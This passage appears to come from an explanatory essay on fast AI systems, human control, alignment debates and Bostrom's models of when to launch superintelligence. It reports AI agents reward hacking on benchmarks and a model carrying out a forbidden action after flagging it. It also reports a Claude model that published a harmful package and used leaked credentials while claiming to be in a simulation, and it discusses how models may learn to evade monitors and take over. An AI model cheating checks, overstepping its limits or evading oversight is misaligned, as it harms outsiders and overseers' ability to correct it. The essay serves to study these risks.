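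The simulation models only how long approvals take, not whether the approver makes good decisions or whether the machine can bypass approval. A delay is useful if people spend it finding out what the machine is doing, but a tired official who approves everything after a day only delays the machine. People are more likely to give proper attention to approvals at a few key steps than to a constant stream of requests. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose a similar approach in which machines would handle routine work alone, people would supervise work of moderate risk, and only people would make the final decision where lives are at stake.

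Because agents may look for ways round a limit, as they did in July 2026, the safest limits are those outside the machine's reach. Luuk suggests designs that "put physics in the loop", so that a digital action can't have its full effect without a physical step. A bank could, for example, require a person to insert a key before any program can erase its backups, so that an agent couldn't erase them unless someone helped it, deliberately or through carelessness.

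### Keeping the machine a tool

People could also avoid building machines that need so much watching. Anthony Aguirre, who devised the story of the slow chief executive, sets out such a plan in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and very high capability. A system with only one of these properties is easiest to manage. AlphaGo, for instance, is superhuman but can only play Go. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and he would ban building systems with all three, at least for now. That would leave tool AI, which people deliberately limit so that they keep making the important decisions.

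Where a tool does act alone, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already provide such figures in other fields where failures can kill. The best reason to believe the figure would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. In 2025, such proofs were feasible only for short programs and simple properties, though he expected AI to extend that range. He would also combine several limited systems, so that people could inspect what passed between them.

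Keep The Future Human acknowledges that its proposal would delay cures for diseases. Aguirre believes people would otherwise lose surprisingly little, because human scientists with excellent tools could do most of what enthusiasts want from superintelligence. Those tools could still help someone design a chemical weapon or manipulate voters, and his answer to whether people can manage them is "a clear...maybe".

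*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), proposes a more specific design, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. It would have no goals of its own. People could use it to speed up research or to guard against other AI systems. Before another AI system acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the action could go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

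This would be a monitor that worked at machine speed and had no reason to side with the agent. But an AI that only answers questions can easily be made to act. If a user asks it which step would best achieve a goal, has a simple program carry out the answer and then asks again, the two programs together are an agent. Bengio's design could prevent the AI from developing its own aims, but people could still supply them.

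In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that commercial competition turns AI tools, which only give advice, into agents, which act on their own. A tool has to wait for someone to act on its advice, so a rival company that lets the machine act directly will be faster and cheaper. He also argued that agents should become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to pursue, and so learn more from the same effort.

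Events since then have largely supported him. Companies that first sold chatbots now run tens of thousands of agents, most intensively in AI research, where competition is fiercest. In the earlier example, the agent did more than 20 times as much work when a person approved one step in a hundred instead of every step. Few companies would give up such a gain while their competitors kept it.

Gwern predicts what companies will do when they are free to choose, which doesn't show that rules are useless. Drug companies could sell medicines much sooner if they skipped clinical trials, but they run the trials because the law requires them and applies to their competitors too. Aguirre's plan also depends on a ban that applies to everyone. That ban would be harder to enforce than drug law, because anyone with a capable tool and a little programming skill could try to turn the tool into an agent. A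 limit on capability would be easier to enforce than a limit on autonomy, because training the most powerful models takes enormous computing power, which is difficult to hide.

### Who may order a stop?

A stop button is of little use if nobody has the authority or a reason to press it. *Who Can Say No?* distinguishes technical control, the ability to monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, which requires particular people with the information, authority, independence and time to use that ability. In June 2026, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the test. They could have stopped it, but they advised that it did not need to stop.

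At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must also approve if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreement but can't block the decision. In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. This access should help evaluators find problems sooner, but it doesn't give them the power to halt the work.

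*Who Can Say No?* proposes that every company name the person who made each important decision, record any objections before the decision takes effect, and protect those who object. The proposal is modeled on a cord that any worker on Toyota's assembly lines may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. Companies should also show that a stop works by using it or testing it in front of independent observers. Another proposal is to publish how long each new system takes to build and to check. If building times kept shrinking while checking times did not, everyone could see that checking was falling behind.

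A company could begin publishing these things immediately, without slowing down or waiting for its rivals, which makes the proposal unusually practical. But publication doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop it. The paper leaves that to later contracts and laws.

There may not be much time to set up monitoring and limits. The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned that today's safeguards may fail once systems can understand and plan around them. If so, a stop mechanism tested only on present models would need to be tested again on each more capable one.

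By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but this would do little about dangers that arise earlier, such as an attack by AI agents during testing. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow.

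Some of the companies want legislation too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Amodei has listed five elements that any effective law should contain, and that he opposes broad federal rules that would override state rules. A law could let officials order every company in the country to stop, which no company can make its rivals do.

Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with speed, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice the earlier pace, it would make three years' worth of progress in that time.

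## If the machine shared human values, would control still matter?

People need monitors and stop buttons because a fast machine might do something they don't want. If it reliably wanted what they want, its speed would be far less dangerous. They could let it act at its own pace because they would have met Wiener's condition of being sure of a purpose before giving it to a machine they can't interrupt in time.

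### Is it easy to give a machine human values?

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk that AI will wipe out humanity at about 1%. Mikhail Samin's *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* quotes a passage in which they concede that future AI may be less controllable in a strict sense, for example because it "thinks faster than humans can directly supervise", but argue that developers could still easily give it human values.

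Their main reason is that developers have much better access to a model than anyone has to another person's brain. Training uses a method called gradient descent, which adjusts every number in a model to improve its results. Belrose and Pope argue that if some of those numbers encoded a secret plan to kill people, training would change them to improve the model's results and destroy the plan in the process. Developers can also repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the model's memory each time so that it can't adapt to them. Most children grow up reasonably kind even though their parents can do none of this.

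Belrose and Pope also expect a model to learn values early. Nearly everyone in a society shares its basic values, and children learn them within a few years, so these values can't be very complicated. A model should therefore learn them before it could do anything catastrophic, and it would then want to stay moral as it became more powerful. People could also use each controllable generation to help control the next.

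Nate Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that nobody doubted AI would work out what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay. He and Belrose meant that a model would come to base its decisions on human values before it could destroy civilisation by itself.

Samin explains how training could produce a model that knows human values without caring about them. A model that cares about something else could understand that it must score well for now. If it scores as well as a model that cares about people, nothing in the training favours the one that cares. Belrose and Pope would answer that the scheming model wastes some of its capacity on scheming, so training should gradually remove the scheme. Whether they are right depends largely on how much capacity a hidden aim takes up. It may be very little, since a person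 can keep a secret ambition for years while doing a job well, though human brains don't learn by gradient descent.

Steven Byrnes, another critic, thinks people could lose control even if a technical solution were easy, because not everyone would use it. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he points out that someone who badly wants to win a war or make a fortune may build an AI that puts that goal ahead of obedience. He adds that Pope and Belrose's essay relies on features of language models. An AI that kept learning as it worked, as people do, would change slightly after every experiment, so tests of yesterday's version might not apply to today's. Belrose answers that developers could include the learning in their tests, and that her argument covers any AI whose inner workings they can adjust directly.

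Using each generation of AI to help control the next depends on every step being very reliable. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on good values and nobody could repair a failure, those values would have about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of surviving 20 generations. Faster AI research would also leave people less time to check each step.

### How well do current models do what people intend?

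In 2023, no model was capable enough for a serious test of these arguments. By 2026, models could do real damage, and researchers had begun to measure how often they "reward hack", or cheat by satisfying a check without doing the task.

In December, Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a comparison of how often AI models cheated across 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra's result supports Belrose and Pope, because it shows that developers can train a very capable model to be honest nearly all the time. But Gemini's rate was almost 80 times Astra's, so capable models aren't automatically honest.

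These rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of the models compared on it, at 11%, but Gray Swan had measured 4.1% for the same model. A low score is therefore good evidence about situations like those in the test and weaker evidence about others.

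Models often cheat even though they know what people want, as Soares's distinction would predict. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave agents real tools and tasks with a loophole in the scoring, and found that the agents that used the loophole were not confused about the task. When the UK's AI Security Institute checked whether models broke the explicit rules of hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out, The Decoder reports. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, says that agents sometimes cheat while citing the instruction not to. But a model might break the rules of a test without ever being inclined to harm people.

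The incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026 were more serious. In four cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, which was untrue because of a mistake in the set-up. Claude Mythos 5 set out to place a harmful package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. It eventually found a free email service and published the package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

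Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this claim by restarting the model partway through the episode and changing the evidence it saw. When its surroundings looked more real, the model admitted more often that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without having done the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

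The rest of the assessment gives Belrose and Pope some support. Anthropic found no concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Additional alignment training also reduced biased reasoning. But developers are supposed to find such faults in experiments before a model can do harm, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. When Anthropic later showed the Mythos 5 episode to one of its newer monitors, the monitor accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

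These models seem to have cared too little about outsiders when a task was at stake. That is less alarming than a secret plan, but Paul Christiano thinks training could make the fault much worse. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. He thinks the odds would be about even if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, and hopes they will be much lower because companies won't do that. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had put the three-year risk at 15% in September, so "high" need not mean more likely than not. He stresses that any such figure is a personal judgement.

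Christiano's reasoning starts from developers rewarding models for high scores. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports his concern that agents punished for cheating may learn to hide it better instead of stopping, and may come to treat the people who restrict them as obstacles. There is some evidence for the first concern. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may accidentally teach models to evade monitors, and that this problem was mainly theoretical until recently. The second concern is still a forecast. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

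### Small faults at high speed

A model with mostly good values can still do a lot of harm if it acts often enough. Suppose a person makes one choice a minute at work, and one choice in 10,000 is harmful. The person makes a harmful choice about every 167 working hours, or roughly every four 40-hour weeks. A machine that makes harmful choices at the same rate but works 50 times as fast makes one about every 3 hours 20 minutes.

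The last column of the table assumes that people need ten working hours to discover and correct a harmful choice.

| Who is choosing | Time between harmful choices | Further harmful choices before people correct the first |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 167 hours | 0.06 |
| One machine at 50 times the pace | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 |
| A thousand such machines | 12 seconds | 3,000 |

The machine does 50 times as much work as the person, so it does no more harm per task. Harm per task is the right measure for small, separate mistakes, just as accidents per kilometre are a fairer measure of drivers than accidents per year. But a person's employer can nearly always correct one mistake before the next happens, whereas the machine may build on its first mistake several times before anyone corrects it. If a harmful choice can't be reversed, how often it happens matters more than how much useful work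 is done in between. To make such choices as rarely as the person, the machine would need to limit them to one in every 500,000 choices.

A thousand copies of one model are also likely to have the same faults. A thousand employees who receive the same misleading message will probably react in different ways, and some will ask a colleague about it, but identical copies may all make the same mistake within seconds.

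Gray Swan's rates can't replace the one-in-10,000 figure, because they come from scenarios designed to measure cheating, and most decisions offer no chance to cheat. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's view that agents get such chances many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent had ten chances a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean one dishonest act every twelve or thirteen days, or four a day if it worked 50 times as fast. The Decoder reports a warning from the UK institute that more capable models could do more harm each time they cheat, even if they cheated no more often. Good values therefore have to become more reliable as machines get faster and more powerful, or people will need more control to make up for the remaining faults.

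### Could people control a machine that wanted what they want?

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that even if developers built a superintelligence with no such faults, people still wouldn't really control it. Like the slow chief executive, they could give orders but would understand too little of what was happening for their orders to mean much.

One way to test whether people control something is to ask what would happen if they gave a different order. If a machine shares its owners' aims, they will rarely want to overrule it, so years of smooth cooperation can't show whether they could. Sharing their values could also make the machine less obedient. If they ordered something it knew they would regret, its concern for them would give it a reason to delay or to talk them out of it, and it would be far better at arguing than they are.

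But most people value having a say in their own lives. A machine that fully shared human values would too, so it would explain its plans, wait for answers to important questions and accept some decisions it thought mistaken. The slow chief executive's staff took over because they cared about the company's success more than the boss's authority. Aguirre's claim is therefore too strong if it covers every machine with human values. It applies best to a machine that wants people to be healthy and prosperous but cares little about who decides how to achieve that.

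Even if a superintelligent machine shared human values, people would have only as much power as it chose to leave them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master who never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, people living under a benevolent superintelligence would not be free, even though it treated them well.

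Samin accepts such an arrangement. He writes that he knows nobody in the community worried about AI who would object to a superintelligence taking control if it were aligned with humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky coined this term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. There is a strong argument that being well served matters more than being in control. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the operation and cares mainly about whether it works. Someone whose child is dying of malaria might reasonably think that insisting on human control is a luxury for people who are already comfortable.

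A patient can trust a surgeon partly because other people can check the surgeon's work, compare results between hospitals and stop a bad doctor from practising. Nobody could do any of this with a superintelligence that had taken control. One reader replied to Samin that such a machine would probably be good if it could exist, but that anyone who thinks they have a plan to create it is almost certainly wrong. Good service would be enough if people knew that the machine's values were right, but if they were wrong about its values, they would have no way to correct the mistake without control.

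Human control also helps a machine serve people well. People's wishes change over time, and they show what they want by complaining, reversing earlier choices and voting leaders out. A machine that learned human values perfectly in 2027 and then made every decision itself would have less and less to learn from, because people could choose only among options it had already arranged.

### Losing influence without a takeover

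In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultural movements need people to spread their ideas. If AI can do all of this more cheaply, these institutions can carry on without most people and have less reason to do what most people want.

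If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work, a general strike would cost it most of its income, so it has to listen to workers. If machines took over most jobs and taxes on people's work fell to 5% of revenue, the same strike would hardly matter. Citizens may still have the vote, but they would have lost one of their main ways of making the government respect it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that get their revenue from oil and depend less on their citizens' consent.

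These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that own the machines can use their wealth to influence laws, which can then make it easier to replace more people. AI that produces most of the news and entertainment can change what people think they deserve. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, since a company that involves slower people in its decisions loses customers to one that doesn't. Even if each AI is perfectly aligned with its owner, the owners' aims together don't produce a society that most people would choose, just as drivers who all want a quick journey can create a traffic jam.

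People might foresee this and use their own AI to resist it. An honest assistant could warn voters that a new law would weaken them, help them organise and negotiate for them faster than they could themselves. A country can also become rich from oil and remain a democracy, as Norway has, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government still needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This suggests that citizens should secure a share of ownership and political power before their labour loses its value, because they will have much less to bargain with afterwards.

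Kulveit and colleagues don't show that this will happen, and how far it could go depends on how many jobs machines can take over. They do show that aligning each machine with its user would not be enough to prevent it. Stopping a dangerous machine takes minutes or hours, but to reverse this process, a society would have to rebuild its companies and public services around people while competing with societies that had not.

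### What does a performance score leave out?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to judging people by how well they perform against machines. In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she criticises definitions such as OpenAI's, which describes artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at economically valuable work. She argues that such definitions leave out much of what makes people human, such as having experiences, caring for one another and taking responsibility for what they do. She fears that people who accept the comparison with machines will come to see themselves as slow and faulty machines, and will give up decisions they ought to make.

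Her objection doesn't make fast machines less dangerous, since a program can empty a bank account whether or not anyone calls it superhuman. The objection is also weak when only the result matters, as in finding a growth in a patient's bowel.

Vallor's point is strongest where people value making a decision as well as its result. Suppose a machine could predict an election result with near certainty in one second. Replacing the vote with the prediction would save money and probably put the same person in office, but nobody would have had to persuade the voters, the voters couldn't have surprised anyone, and the winner would owe office to a machine. An election also gives people time to argue and change their minds. A society could therefore let machines read medical scans at full speed and still insist on choosing its government slowly, even if the machines shared its values.

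### Whose values and whose control?

Belrose and Pope are right that people share many basic values. Nearly everyone thinks cruelty is bad and fairness is good. But two sisters who both believe in fairness can still disagree about whether their mother's house should go to the one who looked after her or be split equally. A machine that shares their values can't satisfy both, and if it decides for them, it has to take a side in a dispute those values don't settle.

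In his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the worry that people who work on alignment want too much control over the values that will guide the future. He points out that human values include tolerance and pluralism, which involve leaving room for those who disagree. An AI with these values might refuse to impose one group's idea of a good life on everyone else. But tolerance has limits, and people disagree about where they are.

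In practice, a machine usually serves whoever owns it. A dictator's AI could be perfectly aligned with its owner and still be extremely dangerous. Greater speed would make it more dangerous, because the dictator could identify and arrest opponents before they had time to organise.

Tyrants have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of obedient machines would never refuse. So stronger control over machines can make everyone less safe except the person in control.

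A machine with a conscience would restore some of that protection, but its makers could no longer be sure of controlling it. One partial solution is to let the machine refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but never resist when people pause or correct it. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, takes roughly this approach and compares the model to a conscientious objector. This works because refusing to act and accepting a stop both leave the machine doing less. Whoever is allowed to retrain the machine still has great power, because they could remove its conscience. That power needs to be divided among people who can check one another.

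### Four combinations of control and values

In the table, good values are values that give proper weight to everyone the machine affects, including people who don't own it.

| | Good values | Bad values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong control | Use it widely, if the people in control answer to others | Use it only for narrow tasks, under constant watch |
| Weak control | Life may go well, but people can't correct a mistake | Don't build it |

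Belrose and Pope think developers can give machines good values even if control is weak. Samin would be content with a machine that had good values and complete power, but doubts anyone knows how to make one. Aguirre thinks people would have too little control over a superintelligence whatever its values, so he would not build one for now. Much of the dispute over fast machines is thus about which combinations of values and control developers can achieve.

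Strong control over a machine with bad values can be useful for a while. A company might use a model it doesn't trust to look for software flaws in a sealed network, and have other programs and people check all its output. But the company's safety would depend on never losing control, and keeping control becomes harder as the machine gets faster. Strong control over a machine with good values is the best case for enthusiasts, because control and good values protect people against different failures. People can stop the machine if its values turn out to be flawed, and the machine can refuse orders from someone with bad intentions.

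Nobody can simply look inside a machine to see what it values. Today's models mostly behave well but still have faults that their makers discover late. Control is easier to test than values, because people can press the stop button and see whether the machine stops, although a capable machine might behave differently in a test. Until there are better ways to examine a machine's values, people have good reason to give it only as much speed and authority as they can still take away. They can relax control later if the machine proves trustworthy, but if they give up control too early, they may need the machine's agreement to get it back.

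## When do the expected benefits justify the risk of going ahead?

Probably nobody will be certain that a superintelligence has good values, or that people could stop it if it didn't. Someone will eventually have to decide whether to accept the remaining danger or wait and try to reduce it. If the superintelligence could cure diseases, people it could have saved will die during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease.

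### Roulette or surgery?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics sometimes make. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation will probably die of the disease. The operation might kill the patient at once or add many years of life. Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in the patient's position, because ageing will kill anyone who doesn't die of something else first.

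He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

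(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33%.

The limit also depends on how much people care about the distant future. The 97% figure assumes that they value a year of life centuries from now as much as a year lived now. If they instead value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years lived now and the 40 years about 18, so the limit falls to 44%.

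In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic imagined a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% long lives. Hardly anyone would agree to this, even though average life expectancy would be the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone long lives. Bostrom replied that his simple model covers only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable, and that people may also object to killing some to benefit others or to such an unequal result. His reply is fair, but it means that a launch can raise average life expectancy and still be wrong.

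### How long is it worth waiting?

A patient may do better to postpone an operation until surgeons have a safer method. Bostrom's next model includes this possibility. Let p be the present risk that a launch kills everyone, r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk each year, and m a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence. Leaving out the small chance of dying after a successful launch, it is worth waiting as long as:

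r × p > m × (1 − p)

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the risk that the year's safety work removes exceeds the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded. Bostrom sets the annual chance of death at 2.5%, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk, against a 1.25% chance of dying and missing a successful launch. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches about 19%, after 9.4 years.

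| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay from 50% | Best delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4, an error that a reader found by repeating the calculation.)

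Very fast and very slow safety progress can therefore both favour an earlier launch. Fast progress makes the machine safe within a few years. Very slow progress makes waiting almost useless, because people die faster than the risk falls. Delays are longest when progress is between these extremes. But "launch" in the upper rows means accepting a 69% or 93% chance of killing everyone, which shows how much the model's results depend on the 1,400 years.

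The best delay also depends on how much people value later years and better years. Each row of the next table adds one assumption to the row above.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
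| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting the future favours a later launch because it reduces the value of life after a launch much more than the value of the years people already expect to have. A better quality of life after the launch raises that value again. But the effect levels off, because once life after a launch is attractive enough, people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching it. The delays in the last column range from none to 29 years under reasonable-sounding assumptions, so a government can't use the model to choose a launch date.

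Bostrom's model makes the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but too many early deaths. The present rate is about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths a year among about 8 billion people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.8% in the same formula raises the best delay from 9.4 years to nearly 20. The true figure would be a few years lower, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they got older.

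People also have conflicting interests in when to launch, which an average hides. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year. A very old person with a 10% chance of dying this year would benefit most from a launch at a risk of about 48%, if safety work were reducing that risk by a tenth a year. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. That holds for the poor only if they would receive the treatments.

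### Fast to the harbour, slow to dock

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety work once a superintelligence exists, followed by slower gains as researchers use up the easier improvements. They can study only weaker systems until they have the real one, which they can then test, adjust and use to help with the work.

In Bostrom's examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then by 25% over the following year. The first period cuts the risk by about 30%, and both together nearly halve it, so a 20% risk would fall to about 10.5%. After that, the risk falls by only 5% or 10% a year, and then by 2% a year. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause therefore lasts from a few months to a few years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then being ready to pause before using it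 fully.

He also argues that the length of the pause should depend on test results instead of a date fixed in advance. In his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a machine with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five. Repeated passes are more informative, but only if the machine isn't behaving well just because it recognises the test.

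This advice depends on most of the danger arising at launch, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. Häggström (2025) also objects, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, that testers have to run a model before they know whether it is safe. If a superintelligence could escape or manipulate its testers, people would already have taken much of the risk by the time the pause began. The argument for building the system quickly and then pausing is weaker in that case, because safety work would be needed before the system was built.

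Competition can also cut a late pause short. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra precautions, since this requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, which would cover the first burst of safety work in his examples but not the year after it.

### What else do people want?

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now. The first part of this reply overlooks that a failed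 launch would kill the children as well as the parents, and that parents commonly accept a shorter life for themselves to protect their children.

It isn't clear that most people want to live for centuries. Bostrom thinks many reject the idea because they associate great age with pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. So very old people value their remaining time highly. But the researchers didn't ask the patients whether they would risk their families' lives to get more of it.

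The model also assumes that everyone gets the benefits. If only a tenth of people received the treatments, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would still be 77%. But the other nine-tenths would gain no extra years, so any added risk of death would be too high for them. The model also leaves out launches that go badly without killing people. Someone in the discussion feared that a few owners of an obedient superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which many people would consider worse than death.

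A good launch would not necessarily end the danger either. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that any deep understanding of nature gives people power to do harm as well as good. For example, the knowledge needed to design a virus that delivers a gene therapy also helps someone design a deadly one. Faster science would uncover such dangers sooner, but many defences would still come only as fast as institutions could put them in place. If a successful launch left people with an extra 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe each year, life expectancy would be about 93 years instead of 1,400. The limit in Bostrom's simple model would then fall from 97% to 57%.

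Bostrom points out that superintelligence might also reduce other dangers, such as war or pandemics. If so, waiting is more dangerous than it looks. It is unknown whether the lasting risks would be higher with superintelligence or without it, but even a small difference matters a great deal because it is repeated every year.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's 2026 calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. Its appeal is that a patient who dies waiting for a cure suffers or misses out on something, whereas someone who is never conceived doesn't. An impersonal perspective also counts the lives that future people could have.

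Bostrom had used the second perspective in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that an enormous number of people could one day live happily across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in developing the technology loses a great deal of possible happiness. But he concluded that people who want the most happiness overall should try to make technological development safe rather than fast. If humanity could flourish for a million years provided it survived, a year's delay would lose a millionth of that future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, so the reduction would be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

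If the survival of humanity is what matters, m in the formula for waiting becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes everyone out, instead of a person's yearly chance of dying. Suppose this chance is 0.1% and superintelligence would remove it. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 29 years.

People can reach a different conclusion from Bostrom's without caring equally about all future people. A reader in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated what would happen in the same example if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. They would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk would fall to about 6% during that wait. Their life expectancy would be about 1,008 years instead of 1,120.

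How much people care about later generations is disputed. One commenter argued that most politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived a happy life. Another replied that falling birth rates and weak climate policies suggest limited concern, and cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Both could be right, because people might do little for the distant future in daily life and still refuse to risk extinction.

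Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He considers it one of several moral theories that share the decision in a "moral parliament", and he thinks working out each theory's implications separately is useful. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the two perspectives give such different answers that a reader who sees only one calculation learns little about when to launch.

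### More money or more years?

Many enthusiasts also expect AI to make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024), whose model of research bottlenecks appeared earlier, asks how much danger this would justify. He models a society that chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. In an example summarised by The Digital Speaker, incomes grow by 10% a year and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1%. Incomes rise about 50-fold over 40 years, and people might accept a one-in-three chance of dying for that gain.

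The logic is simple enough to follow by hand. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of a person's spending. Another year of AI raises spending by 10% and brings a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worth having as long as:

10% > 1% × v

Jones starts with a v of about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra money benefits them less. They should stop going ahead with AI when v reaches 10, and how soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls.

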